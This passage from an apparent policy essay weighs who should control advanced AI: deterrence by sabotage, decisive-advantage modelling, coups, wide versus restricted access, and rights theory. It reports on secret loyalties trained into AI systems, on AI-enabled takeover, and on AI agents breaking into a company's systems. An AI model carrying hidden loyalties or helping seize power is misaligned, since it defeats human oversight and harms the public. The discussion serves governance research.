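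Katzke and Futerman draw their account of the main obstacle to arms control from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who studied why it is so rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying without exposing its other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be easier for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and could be kept separate from ordinary civilian and military uses. They acknowledge that it would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

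### Deterrence by sabotage

Fearon's declining state can't stop its rival from growing, but a state that leads in AI can choose not to finish its project, and a threat might persuade it to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on such a threat, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would start a nuclear war it could not survive.

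Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project. They would begin with espionage. They could then move to covert sabotage, such as bribing insiders or degrading a training run, and after that to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. If those failed, they could launch missile strikes on data centres and, finally, begin wider hostilities.

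Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already the situation because large data centres are hard to protect. They estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

In the worked case, a leader that expects an attack gets 0.4 if it builds and an equal share of 0.5 if it holds off. Its vulnerability therefore helps to solve the commitment problem, because others can believe its promise not to seek a monopoly if they can wreck the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues give the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent, since the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences to preserve deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that MAIM has an advantage, because each side slows the other down instead of speeding itself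 up.

#### Detection

A state can sabotage a rival's AI project only if it notices the project in time. In the worked case, a leader that builds in secret and succeeds gets half of the present and 95% of the future, which is worth 0.905. The leader is deterred only if the chance that its rival will notice and attack is above about 80%.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not whether the company inside has found a better training method. AI capability is also much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and two governments could reach different conclusions from the same evidence about who is ahead.

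Poor detection can also lead a rival to attack a state that isn't trying to dominate anyone. By the calculation above, a rival offered an equal split would attack if it thought there was more than a 25% chance that the leader was about to gain a decisive advantage, and its estimate could be wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could examine a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer was complying, without revealing any secrets to human inspectors. They call this idea speculative but increasingly plausible. Such inspections would help, but they would also make MAIM more like the treaties its proponents hoped to avoid. One of its supposed advantages was that it needs only a shared understanding of the situation, without lengthy negotiations.

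#### Escalation

A state is more likely to carry out small-scale, covert sabotage than a missile strike, but such sabotage is less of a deterrent. Suppose it stops the leader's project, restores the equal split and lowers the leader's payoff by only 0.02. A leader that tries and fails gets 0.48, barely less than the 0.5 it would have had without trying. It would go ahead unless the chance of being caught was above 95%, and it could try again afterwards. A missile strike would hurt more, but few governments would want to launch one against a nuclear power.

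AI may also improve computer security. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects become very hard to sabotage covertly, MAIM would have to depend on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

To reduce these risks, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend developing a wider range of cyberattacks, making the steps of escalation clear to everyone, and building data centres far from cities. They also note that training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. But covert sabotage works better for delaying a rival than for deterring one, because a failure that looks like an ordinary bug doesn't warn the rival against trying again.

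#### Resilience

Some researchers at RAND want to rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the systems AI depends on more resilient.

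The effect of resilience depends on which side has it. If the leader's data centres can survive an attack, the rival gains less by attacking, and in the worked case the peace would hold if an attack's chance of success were low enough. But the leader could then safely pursue a monopoly, the outcome MAIM is meant to prevent. If the weaker side is resilient, it has less to fear from the leader's success. Once the weaker side could count on a third of the future whatever the leader did, the leader could offer it enough to keep the peace.

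### Would a lead be decisive?

Preventive war makes sense only if the rival expects to lose nearly everything later. Fearon doubts it would lose that much. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to locate every nuclear submarine or build a perfect missile defence. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to build AGI first.

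If the sceptics are right, rivals have less reason to attack a leader, but the leader also won't be strong enough to make everyone else stop, as the case for a single holder requires. An advantage large enough to end the race by force could also frighten the other side into acting first. Fear may cause a war even if the advantage is imaginary, since a government that believes its deterrent is about to fail may be quick to shoot in a crisis.

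Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks when a temporary lead would become permanent. His model tracks the gaps between two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, in AI quality, AI use, hardware and capital. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months. In the model, the lead becomes permanent if the leader's advantages reinforce each other faster than they fade.

Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. If there is enough hardware for both blocs, a lead grows when the product of the strengths of these two effects is greater than the product of the rates at which the gaps in AI quality and use fade. If each gap fades at 20% a year, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Two effects of 0.1 give 0.01, so the lead disappears, while two effects of 0.3 give 0.09, so it grows. When hardware is scarce, a lead can also grow because the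 richer bloc can afford to build more data centres.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The lead faded in about 21% of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was also growing, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. The length of the head start had little effect on whether the lead lasted and mainly affected how large the gap became. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap rose from 46% for a 3-month head start to 62% for a 24-month one.

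The figure of one half depends on the range of assumptions Sytsma chose, so it is not a probability that a lead will be decisive. In 96% of the runs with a 100-fold gap, a lead in AI quality made itself grow, as it might if AI systems did the research. Sytsma drew the rate of this growth from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, and that range alone made 62.5% of the draws positive. He based the upper limit partly on the assumption that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up from automated research, while the rest spread to others. If the leader kept only a tenth, the same formula would give an upper limit of about 0.21, and 41% of the draws would be positive.

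The model is more informative about how long a follower can wait before acting. Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich, then restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its expansion of hardware. The table gives the share of runs in which this prevented a 100-fold gap.

| Strength of the restrictions | When AI progress feeds itself | When it does not |
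|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Strong | 12% | 93% |

If AI progress speeds up further progress, most peaceful measures will no longer work by the time a follower has clear evidence of the leader's dominance. The follower therefore has a reason to act early, while it is still unsure whether the lead will last. This is another way a commitment problem can lead to an unnecessary conflict.

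The advantage in this model is purely economic. Sytsma says it doesn't imply the power to coerce others, and a much poorer state with a working nuclear deterrent might still be able to protect itself. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it.

### What keeps the winner to its word

One actor might still gain a decisive advantage without a war. The commitment problem would remain, because the winner could do without most of the people it had promised a share of the benefits.

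AI also weakens Hobbes's argument that a king needs prosperous subjects. Rulers have usually depended on other people to pay taxes, run the administration and fight. If AI replaces them, the ruler can be rich and secure while everyone else is poor. In Sytsma's model, income that used to be paid as wages goes to AI services instead, so who benefits depends on who owns the AI systems.

Someone who seizes power today needs the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could remove that need. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that person rather than to the law. Someone could train a secret loyalty into AI systems that the army and the civil service later adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself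 and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons and break into computer networks.

Needing many people to cooperate can make a coup much less likely to succeed. Suppose a coup requires ten commanders, each of whom has an independent 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of them, the plotters need only two people, and the chance rises to 64%. In reality, refusals are not independent, since one officer's refusal may encourage others. Replacing the first few people who would have refused could therefore matter more than it does in this calculation.

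*The Manhattan Trap* makes a similar point about the United States. If superintelligence gives a country a decisive advantage over other countries, it also gives the few people who control it a decisive advantage over everyone else in that country. A project meant to protect democracy from foreign dictators could therefore create a dictatorship at home. A race would make this more likely because the work would be fast and secret.

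Davidson and colleagues recommend building AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, just as soldiers should refuse an illegal order. They also recommend independent checks for secret loyalties and wider access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no small group has them to itself. But a built-in rule against helping with a coup protects people only as long as nobody can secretly train it out of the system. Someone other than the holder would therefore have to control changes to the system, and would need that authority before the holder became strong enough to refuse this oversight.

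There may be time to arrange this. AI systems depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews, and the people who run these could withhold their cooperation until robots can replace them. So the holder of an advantage in AI would still need other people at first. The danger is that each replacement looks reasonable by itself, since it saves money or makes an army more effective, while the number of people who could stop a coup keeps falling.

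A promise to share is also more credible if the holder gives something up in advance, for example by installing chips on a partner's territory, where the partner physically controls them. Payments promised for later depend on the holder's goodwill. Rendall and colleagues mention a more distant possibility, that AGI itself might enable countries to make binding commitments. All the parties would then need to trust the system that carried out the agreement, and that trust would depend on who built it and who could change it.

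### Comparing the possible holders

A single holder could be a company, a state, a coalition of states or an international body. They differ in who could remove them, who could inspect their work and who would have a claim on the gains.

| Holder | Who can remove it? | Who can inspect it? | Who shares the gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Its board can replace its leaders, and its government can take it over | Auditors and regulators, if the law gives them access | Owners and customers, and the public through taxes |
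| State | In a democracy, voters, the legislature and the courts | Legislators and judges, within the limits of secrecy | Citizens, as far as the government chooses |
| Coalition of states | Members that control something the project needs | Officials from the member states | Members, under a treaty |
| International body | Member states, under its voting rules | All members, if its charter allows it | Everyone the charter includes |

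All the entries in the table describe the situation before the holder has a decisive advantage. After that, a formal right to remove the holder is useful only if someone can still enforce it. A government can take over a company because it has police and the company doesn't. If the company's AI could defeat the police, the government would still have the legal right to take over the company but couldn't enforce it.

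A state already has an army and a police force, so less stops it from using AI against its own people. But a democratic state has elections, courts and a tradition of obeying them, while a company's board answers mainly to its shareholders. People in other countries have no vote in either case.

The members of a coalition keep some power over it if each controls something it needs. Taiwan, for example, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and could stop supplying them. This leverage would shrink if the country hosting the data centres stockpiled chips or learned to make its own. The host could also seize the data centres.

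Splitting control of the switch would be more robust. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as a way to stabilise a standoff, and a coalition could extend the idea by requiring several members to approve any major use of the system. Suppose each of five members has an independent 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to seize power. If one member controls the system, the risk of misuse is 10%. If any three must agree, it falls to about 0.9%. Requiring unanimity would reduce it almost to zero but let any one member block everything. If each had a 10% chance of refusing a legitimate use, that use would be blocked 41% of the time, compared with 0.9% under the three-member rule. The figures would be worse if the same crisis affected several members at once.

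An international body would include the most people, which reduces the risk of both preventive attack and abuse of power. China might have strong reason to attack a project run by an American company, the US government or an alliance of democracies, but much less reason to attack one that it partly owns and can inspect. Such a body would be hard to establish. According to Rendall and colleagues, proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI face some of the obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy. Once established, it might also be the hardest holder to remove if it went wrong, because no major power would remain outside it.

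A less ambitious proposal is to merge the leading American and allied projects into one. Hadshar and Davidson analysed it in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation. They were unsure whether a merger would reduce racing overall, because it would end the race between Western companies but might lead China to race harder. They were also unsure how it would affect security, because a single project might be better protected against theft, but spies would have more reason to attack it.

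They were more confident that a merger would concentrate power, because it would remove the checks that several projects provide on each other and on the government. They tentatively concluded that merging would be a bad idea. A common rule for several projects would preserve those checks. Rivals abroad would remain a problem, but if one project's leaders tried to seize power, other projects with comparable AI systems could expose or resist them.

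## Giving access to everyone: individual freedom against shared risk

If several AI projects can keep each other's leaders in check, giving everyone a capable system might protect people even better, but it would also give one to anyone who wanted to do harm.

### Counting the holders

In the earlier example, where each holder had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk rose from 0.1% with a thousand holders to 63% with a million. In general, if *n* holders each have an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, because (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that none of them does.

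A single holder is dangerous too. If it has a 5% chance of abusing its power catastrophically, and *p* is one in a million, wide access is safer until about 51,000 people have the technology. That threshold depends on *p*, which nobody knows. It falls to about 5,100 if *p* is one in 100,000 and rises to 513,000 if *p* is one in ten million. It also depends on the period. If the 5% is a one-off risk that the single holder's leaders turn out to be tyrants, while the users' risk recurs every year, the threshold over ten years is only 5,100 people, even with *p* at one in a million.

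The formula assumes that the holders' risks are independent, but some of the uncertainty is about the technology and affects every holder at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI makes mass destruction easy, in which case *p* is one in 10,000, and a 99% chance that *p* is zero. The average *p* is still one in a million, but the total risk for a million holders falls from 63% to 1%, because there is a 99% chance that adding holders adds no risk. Someone who believes this should prefer wide access to the single holder, no matter how many people have access.

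Correlation can also increase the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that failures may spread if essential institutions all depend on the same models. Suppose society can cope with nine failures in a year but not ten, and each of a million holders has a one in a million chance of failing that year. If they fail independently, the chance of ten or more failures is about one in nine million. If they all run the same model and a shared flaw makes them fail together, the chance is one in a million.

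Holders can also use AI for defence. If defenders stop 99% of attempts, the risk from a million holders falls from 63% to 1%. Wide access might improve the defence, since more people would look for weaknesses. If doubling the number of holders halved the share of attempts that succeed, extra holders would add almost no risk. This is more plausible for software, where one person's fix can protect everyone, than for a virus that spreads before anyone can make a vaccine.

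Catastrophes differ in how much they destroy and whether people can recover. If a million holders each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing an incident in a given year, there will be one incident a year on average. If each incident destroys 0.1% of what people would otherwise have had that year, wide access causes an average loss of 0.1% a year. A single holder with a 5% chance of permanently taking half of what everyone would have had causes an average loss of 2.5% a year, which is 25 times as much. But if one incident in a hundred destroyed everything for good, the chance of that happening would pass 2.5% within three years, and wide access would then be worse.

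Permanence can therefore count against either arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki treat a permanent loss of human influence over the future as an existential catastrophe even if people survive and prosper, a definition that would cover rule by a secure and generous dictator.

The safest number of holders may be somewhere between one and everyone. Suppose the risk that someone dominates everyone else is 5% with one holder and falls in proportion to the number of holders, while each holder adds a risk *p* of catastrophe of one in a million. With *n* holders, the total risk is about 0.05/*n* + *np*, which is lowest, at about 0.04%, with some 220 holders. This estimate is optimistic, because holders might collude, and it leaves out any race between them. Still, it shows how someone can consistently fear both a monopoly and universal access.

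### When one optimist is enough

A holder doesn't have to be malicious to cause harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody. All the members want what is best for everyone but may misjudge what that is. The action goes ahead if even one member thinks it is a good idea, so the decision depends on the most optimistic judgement in the group.

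Suppose five developers have similar models, and each decides whether to publish the weights. Publication would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. The developers' estimates are −2.2, −1.5, −1.0, −0.6 and +0.3. Their average is correct and four of them hold back, but the fifth publishes because its own estimate is positive.

In the general model, each of *N* developers estimates the value of a release as its true value *V* plus a random error, and *F*(*d*) is the probability that an error is below *d*. If *V* is negative, a given developer wrongly estimates a positive value with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*), and at least one of the *N* does so with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and *V* is −1, the chance of a harmful release is 16% with one developer, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

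These developers have no selfish motives. If each also expected a private gain of 0.5 from publishing, the chance that at least one of five publishes would rise from 58% to 84%. The unilateralist's curse is weaker if the developers rely on the same evidence and make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, five developers would be no more likely to publish than one.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position act alone less often, by just enough to cancel the bias. They suggest three ways to do this:

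- **Sharing information.** The developers can compare their evidence before anyone acts. Anthropic did something like this in 2026, when its unreleased models found a theoretical weakness in mathematics used for encryption. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*, an outside cryptography researcher was able to review the findings before the company published them.
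- **Raising the threshold.** Each developer can ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one version of the model, a lone developer should act on any estimate above 0, but each of two developers should wait for 0.54 and each of four for 1. This works even if they can't talk to each other.
- **Deferring to the group.** The developers can follow the law or hold a vote, and still disagree with the result.

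With five developers, a majority vote reduces the chance of the harmful release from 58% to 3%, but it also blocks some good releases. If the true value were +0.5, at least one developer would choose to publish 99.7% of the time, but a majority would do so only 83% of the time. If each developer had a veto, the release would go ahead only 16% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a veto reverses the problem, since the most pessimistic member then decides for everyone.

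Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to the principle of conformity. Had Daniel Ellsberg followed it, he might not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US study of the Vietnam War, since most of the people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle might not have improved history, a point that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, emphasizes. But they reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that scholars in the past may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. If so, whether the principle helps depends on how much pressure to conform already exists.

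The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that many people wrongly think the curse affects all agents, including rational ones. Rational agents would allow for it by setting higher thresholds, like those above. This is somewhat reassuring if developers know how many others face the same choice and care about the same outcome, but less so for a company that profits from publishing.

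The Ellsberg case also raises the question of who should vote. Millions of outsiders might have wanted him to publish. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote limited to those able to act may be biased, because people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have become able to do it. In AI, a vote among leading developers would exclude anyone who had refused to build such systems, as well as nearly everyone who would bear the risk.

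### The vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't un-invent it.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than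 half in world output lasting over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but doesn't claim that it is true.

He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
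| 2a | Powerful actors have a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | Whichever state launches its nuclear weapons first is safe from retaliation |
| 2b | Many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster | The climate is several times as sensitive to emissions as it really is |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet |

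Wide access to AI matters most for Type 1. Types 2a and 2b resemble the arms race and the shared pasture. Their danger comes from states, so restricting individuals would do little to reduce it.

For Type 1, Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. He also doubts that dissuading some of them would help much. In the formula for independent holders, if there are a million holders, halving *p* from one in a million lowers the risk from 63% to 39%. Bostrom expects a reduction of only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number needed could be anywhere from one to a thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the number of attackers would make a difference in only about a tenth of cases.

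He concludes that a general defence would need extremely effective preventive policing, and he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems would analyse the recordings in real time, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He also calls for global governance strong enough to make states cooperate, since a single state that refused to police its citizens could endanger everyone.

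A surveillance system on this scale would accuse many innocent people. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be about 8,000 plotters worldwide. A system that caught 99% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 80 million innocent people, or 10,000 for every plotter. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even to meet that ratio, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000.

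Bostrom also acknowledges the political dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Suppose a world authority would prevent 80% of such disasters but had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and the two outcomes were equally bad. It would be worth creating only if the chance of devastation without it were above 6.25%. Bostrom doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall, and says he has left out most of the arguments against these measures.

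Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making it easier for small groups to destroy civilisation, and he warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom argues against waiting for evidence before building anything like the Panopticon, because such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days. He suggests building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused, but concedes that this could still make oppression more likely. The people in charge of the unused system would be making the same kind of promise as a single holder.

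More limited measures can cover particular dangers. In biology, Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA to order, so that not everyone can buy a synthesis machine. More generally, he recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

### The case for wide access

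Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, also wants protective technology to come first, but he doesn't want a central authority to run it. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called his approach "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and *acc* for acceleration. He favours tools such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software, which make attacks less effective without giving anyone new power over others. In the formula, these tools reduce *p* for every holder.

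Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict controls on developing models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build them. Those organisations would have the full model, while everyone else could use only the products they chose to sell. Howard would rather regulate how people use AI. He argues that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it.

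Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that limiting who has powerful AI would be very hard to enforce and would make society more fragile, since everyone would depend on a few providers. They prefer resilience, which includes protecting the systems that attackers would target. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

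Access also allows independent scrutiny. Researchers who have a model's weights can repeat a developer's tests, study how the model works and look for the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe, although they might miss a well-hidden one. A company that provides access only through its own service can withdraw it from a critic.

Both sides can cite events from 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, finds this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example,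 can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Defenders therefore need both the tools and the time to use them. If a hospital takes twelve weeks to repair a weakness that criminals can exploit after one, it is exposed for eleven weeks even though both sides have the same model. If it gets the model twelve weeks before the criminals do, it can finish in time. This is a reason to give defenders early access, but doing so doesn't require a permanent monopoly.

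Open weights also protect less against domination than they may seem to. A company with a thousand times as much computing power as its critics can run a thousand times as many copies of the same model. Buterin, Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions concentrate power, but removing them would leave much of that power concentrated unless computing power were also widely shared.

### How long a restriction can last

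A developer that keeps its model closed can control who uses that model, but not who uses a similar one that another developer publishes later. Its restriction can therefore limit access to those capabilities only until the second model is published.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability. Its earlier estimate was three months.

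The gap in hacking ability appears to be longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a similar gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

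These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, although some of the difference may come from the companies that host the open models for private tests. Raschka notes that developers may also have had stronger models in private before releasing them. The gap could also grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports an estimate of nine months for Chinese models, because the US has tightened access to chips and American companies have made it harder to train new models on their models' answers.

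Current evidence therefore suggests that secrecy at the leading companies delays wide access by three months to a year. To keep a capability restricted for longer, governments would have to stop every developer able to match it from publishing, or deny those developers the means to build it. Without such controls, a single developer willing to publish could give everyone access, as in the unilateralist's curse.

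The benefit of a delay depends on how people use it. Suppose a thousand people have a model for six months and then a million people get it. With *p* at one in a million per year, the risk is 0.05% in the first six months and 39% in the next six. If defenders use the first six months to learn how to stop 90% of attempts, the later risk falls to about 5%.

The US government has begun to plan on this basis. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* describes a joint statement that three federal cybersecurity bodies issued on 2 December 2026, after AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they expect criminals and hostile states to acquire these capabilities eventually, and want industry and government to upgrade their systems faster. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match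 frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI has warned that the shrinking gap between open-weight and frontier models gives defenders less time to make such upgrades.

### How formal theory represents freedom

The calculations so far treat freedom as a means to other ends, such as better defences or protection against a tyrant. Many people also think they have a right to use a technology, or a right not to have others impose a risk on them, whatever the calculations show. Economists and philosophers have tried to include such rights in formal models since at least 1970, when Amartya Sen published *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*.

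Sen's example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned as obscene. It can be read by a prude, by a man Sen calls lewd, or by nobody. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the other man to it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because he enjoys the prude's discomfort, and would otherwise prefer to read it himself.

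| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd man reads it |
| **Lewd man** | Prude reads it | Lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

A liberal would let each man decide about his own reading. The prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it. The lewd man would rather read it than have nobody read it, so his reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man. Society's ranking therefore goes in a circle, and whichever outcome society picks, another one is better.

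Sen proved that this is a general problem. If a rule applies to every possible set of preferences, respects unanimous preferences, and lets at least two people each decide one matter of their own, it will sometimes leave society with no best choice.

The paradox depends on preferences about what other people do, which are common in disputes over AI. A developer who wants nobody to build superintelligence, but would rather build it than leave it to someone less careful, ranks the outcomes in the same order as the prude. But the lewd man's reading does no harm beyond offending the prude, while a neighbour's AI system might cause physical harm. To apply Sen's argument to AI, people would first have to agree on which uses are private, and that is much of what they disagree about.

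Some critics of Sen thought he had misdescribed rights. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a right lets a person settle some feature of the world, rather than ranking outcomes for society, and that society then chooses among the outcomes that remain. Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura developed this idea in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992) using game forms. A game form lists the players, the moves open to each and the outcome of every combination of moves, but not the players' preferences. In this framework, a right is a move that a player may make and nobody may stop.

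They illustrated the difference with two people who each choose a white or a blue shirt without knowing what the other will wear. The first would most like them both to wear white, but would hate to be in white while the other wore blue, so he plays safe and wears blue. The other wears white. On Sen's definition the first person's right has been violated, because he would have preferred them both in white, and that outcome differs from the actual one only in his own shirt. In the game form nobody has violated his right, because he chose his own shirt.

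This account separates having a right from getting a good result, but it doesn't resolve the conflict. If the prude and the lewd man each control their own reading, they may still end up with one outcome when both would prefer another. They could sign a contract that commits the prude to reading the book and the lewd man to not reading it. Someone would then have to check what each was reading, and in later work Sen objected to that kind of intrusion. The same difficulty comes up whenever an agreement on AI requires inspectors to look at what people do on their own computers.

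The difference matters when a payoff table represents a limit on AI access. Suppose a woman may run any model she likes and chooses an assistant worth 10 to her. A new law then makes that assistant the only one she may use. Her payoff is 10 in both cases, so a table that records only the result shows no loss, even though the game form shows that she has lost all her other moves.

A payoff table could include a person's freedom by adding 1 to her payoff for having the choice. Her freedom would then count like any other good, and a large enough benefit to other people would outweigh it. Suppose a limit on access lowers the payoffs of a million people by 1 each and removes a 5% chance of a disaster that would lower total payoffs by 100 million. The limit prevents an expected loss of 5 million and causes a loss of 1 million, so the expected total is higher with the limit. If the chance of disaster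 were 0.5%, the limit would prevent an expected loss of only 500,000, and the expected total would be higher with open access.

Neither answer would satisfy someone who thinks in terms of rights. A defender of open access may object that the first calculation lets a majority make itself safer by restricting other people's liberty. A bystander may object that the second lets strangers risk her life without her consent if they gain enough from it. Both could accept every number in the table and still disagree about who may decide.

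A payoff table can also fail to show the danger of a well-behaved single holder. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. Suppose a company could cut off anyone's access to AI but never does. Its customers get the same payoffs as if it lacked that power. A game form, however, includes the company's unused move, so it shows that they depend on its goodwill.

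Game forms specify who can do what, but not who should be able to. A right to run any model and a right to be free of the risks it creates can't both be unlimited. Someone has to decide how to limit them, and estimates of the risk are still relevant to that decision.

### Access in stages and tiers

There are many options between a closed model and public weights. Staged access extends a capability to more people over time, while tiered access gives users different capabilities depending on who they are or what they need.

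Staged access makes particular sense for weights, because a developer can't recall them once they are published. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026 and later released an open-weight version, according to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*. The interval helps only if defenders get the model early and outsiders can test it; otherwise it just extends the company's commercial lead.

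As an example of tiered access, suppose a thousand researchers and security specialists get a model's full capabilities after background checks that reduce *p* to one in ten million a year. A million other people get a version whose safeguards stop 99% of dangerous attempts, which reduces *p* to one in 100 million. The total risk is about 1% a year, compared with 63% if everyone had the full version without safeguards. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the million ordinary users, so better safeguards on their version would reduce it more than further checks on the researchers.

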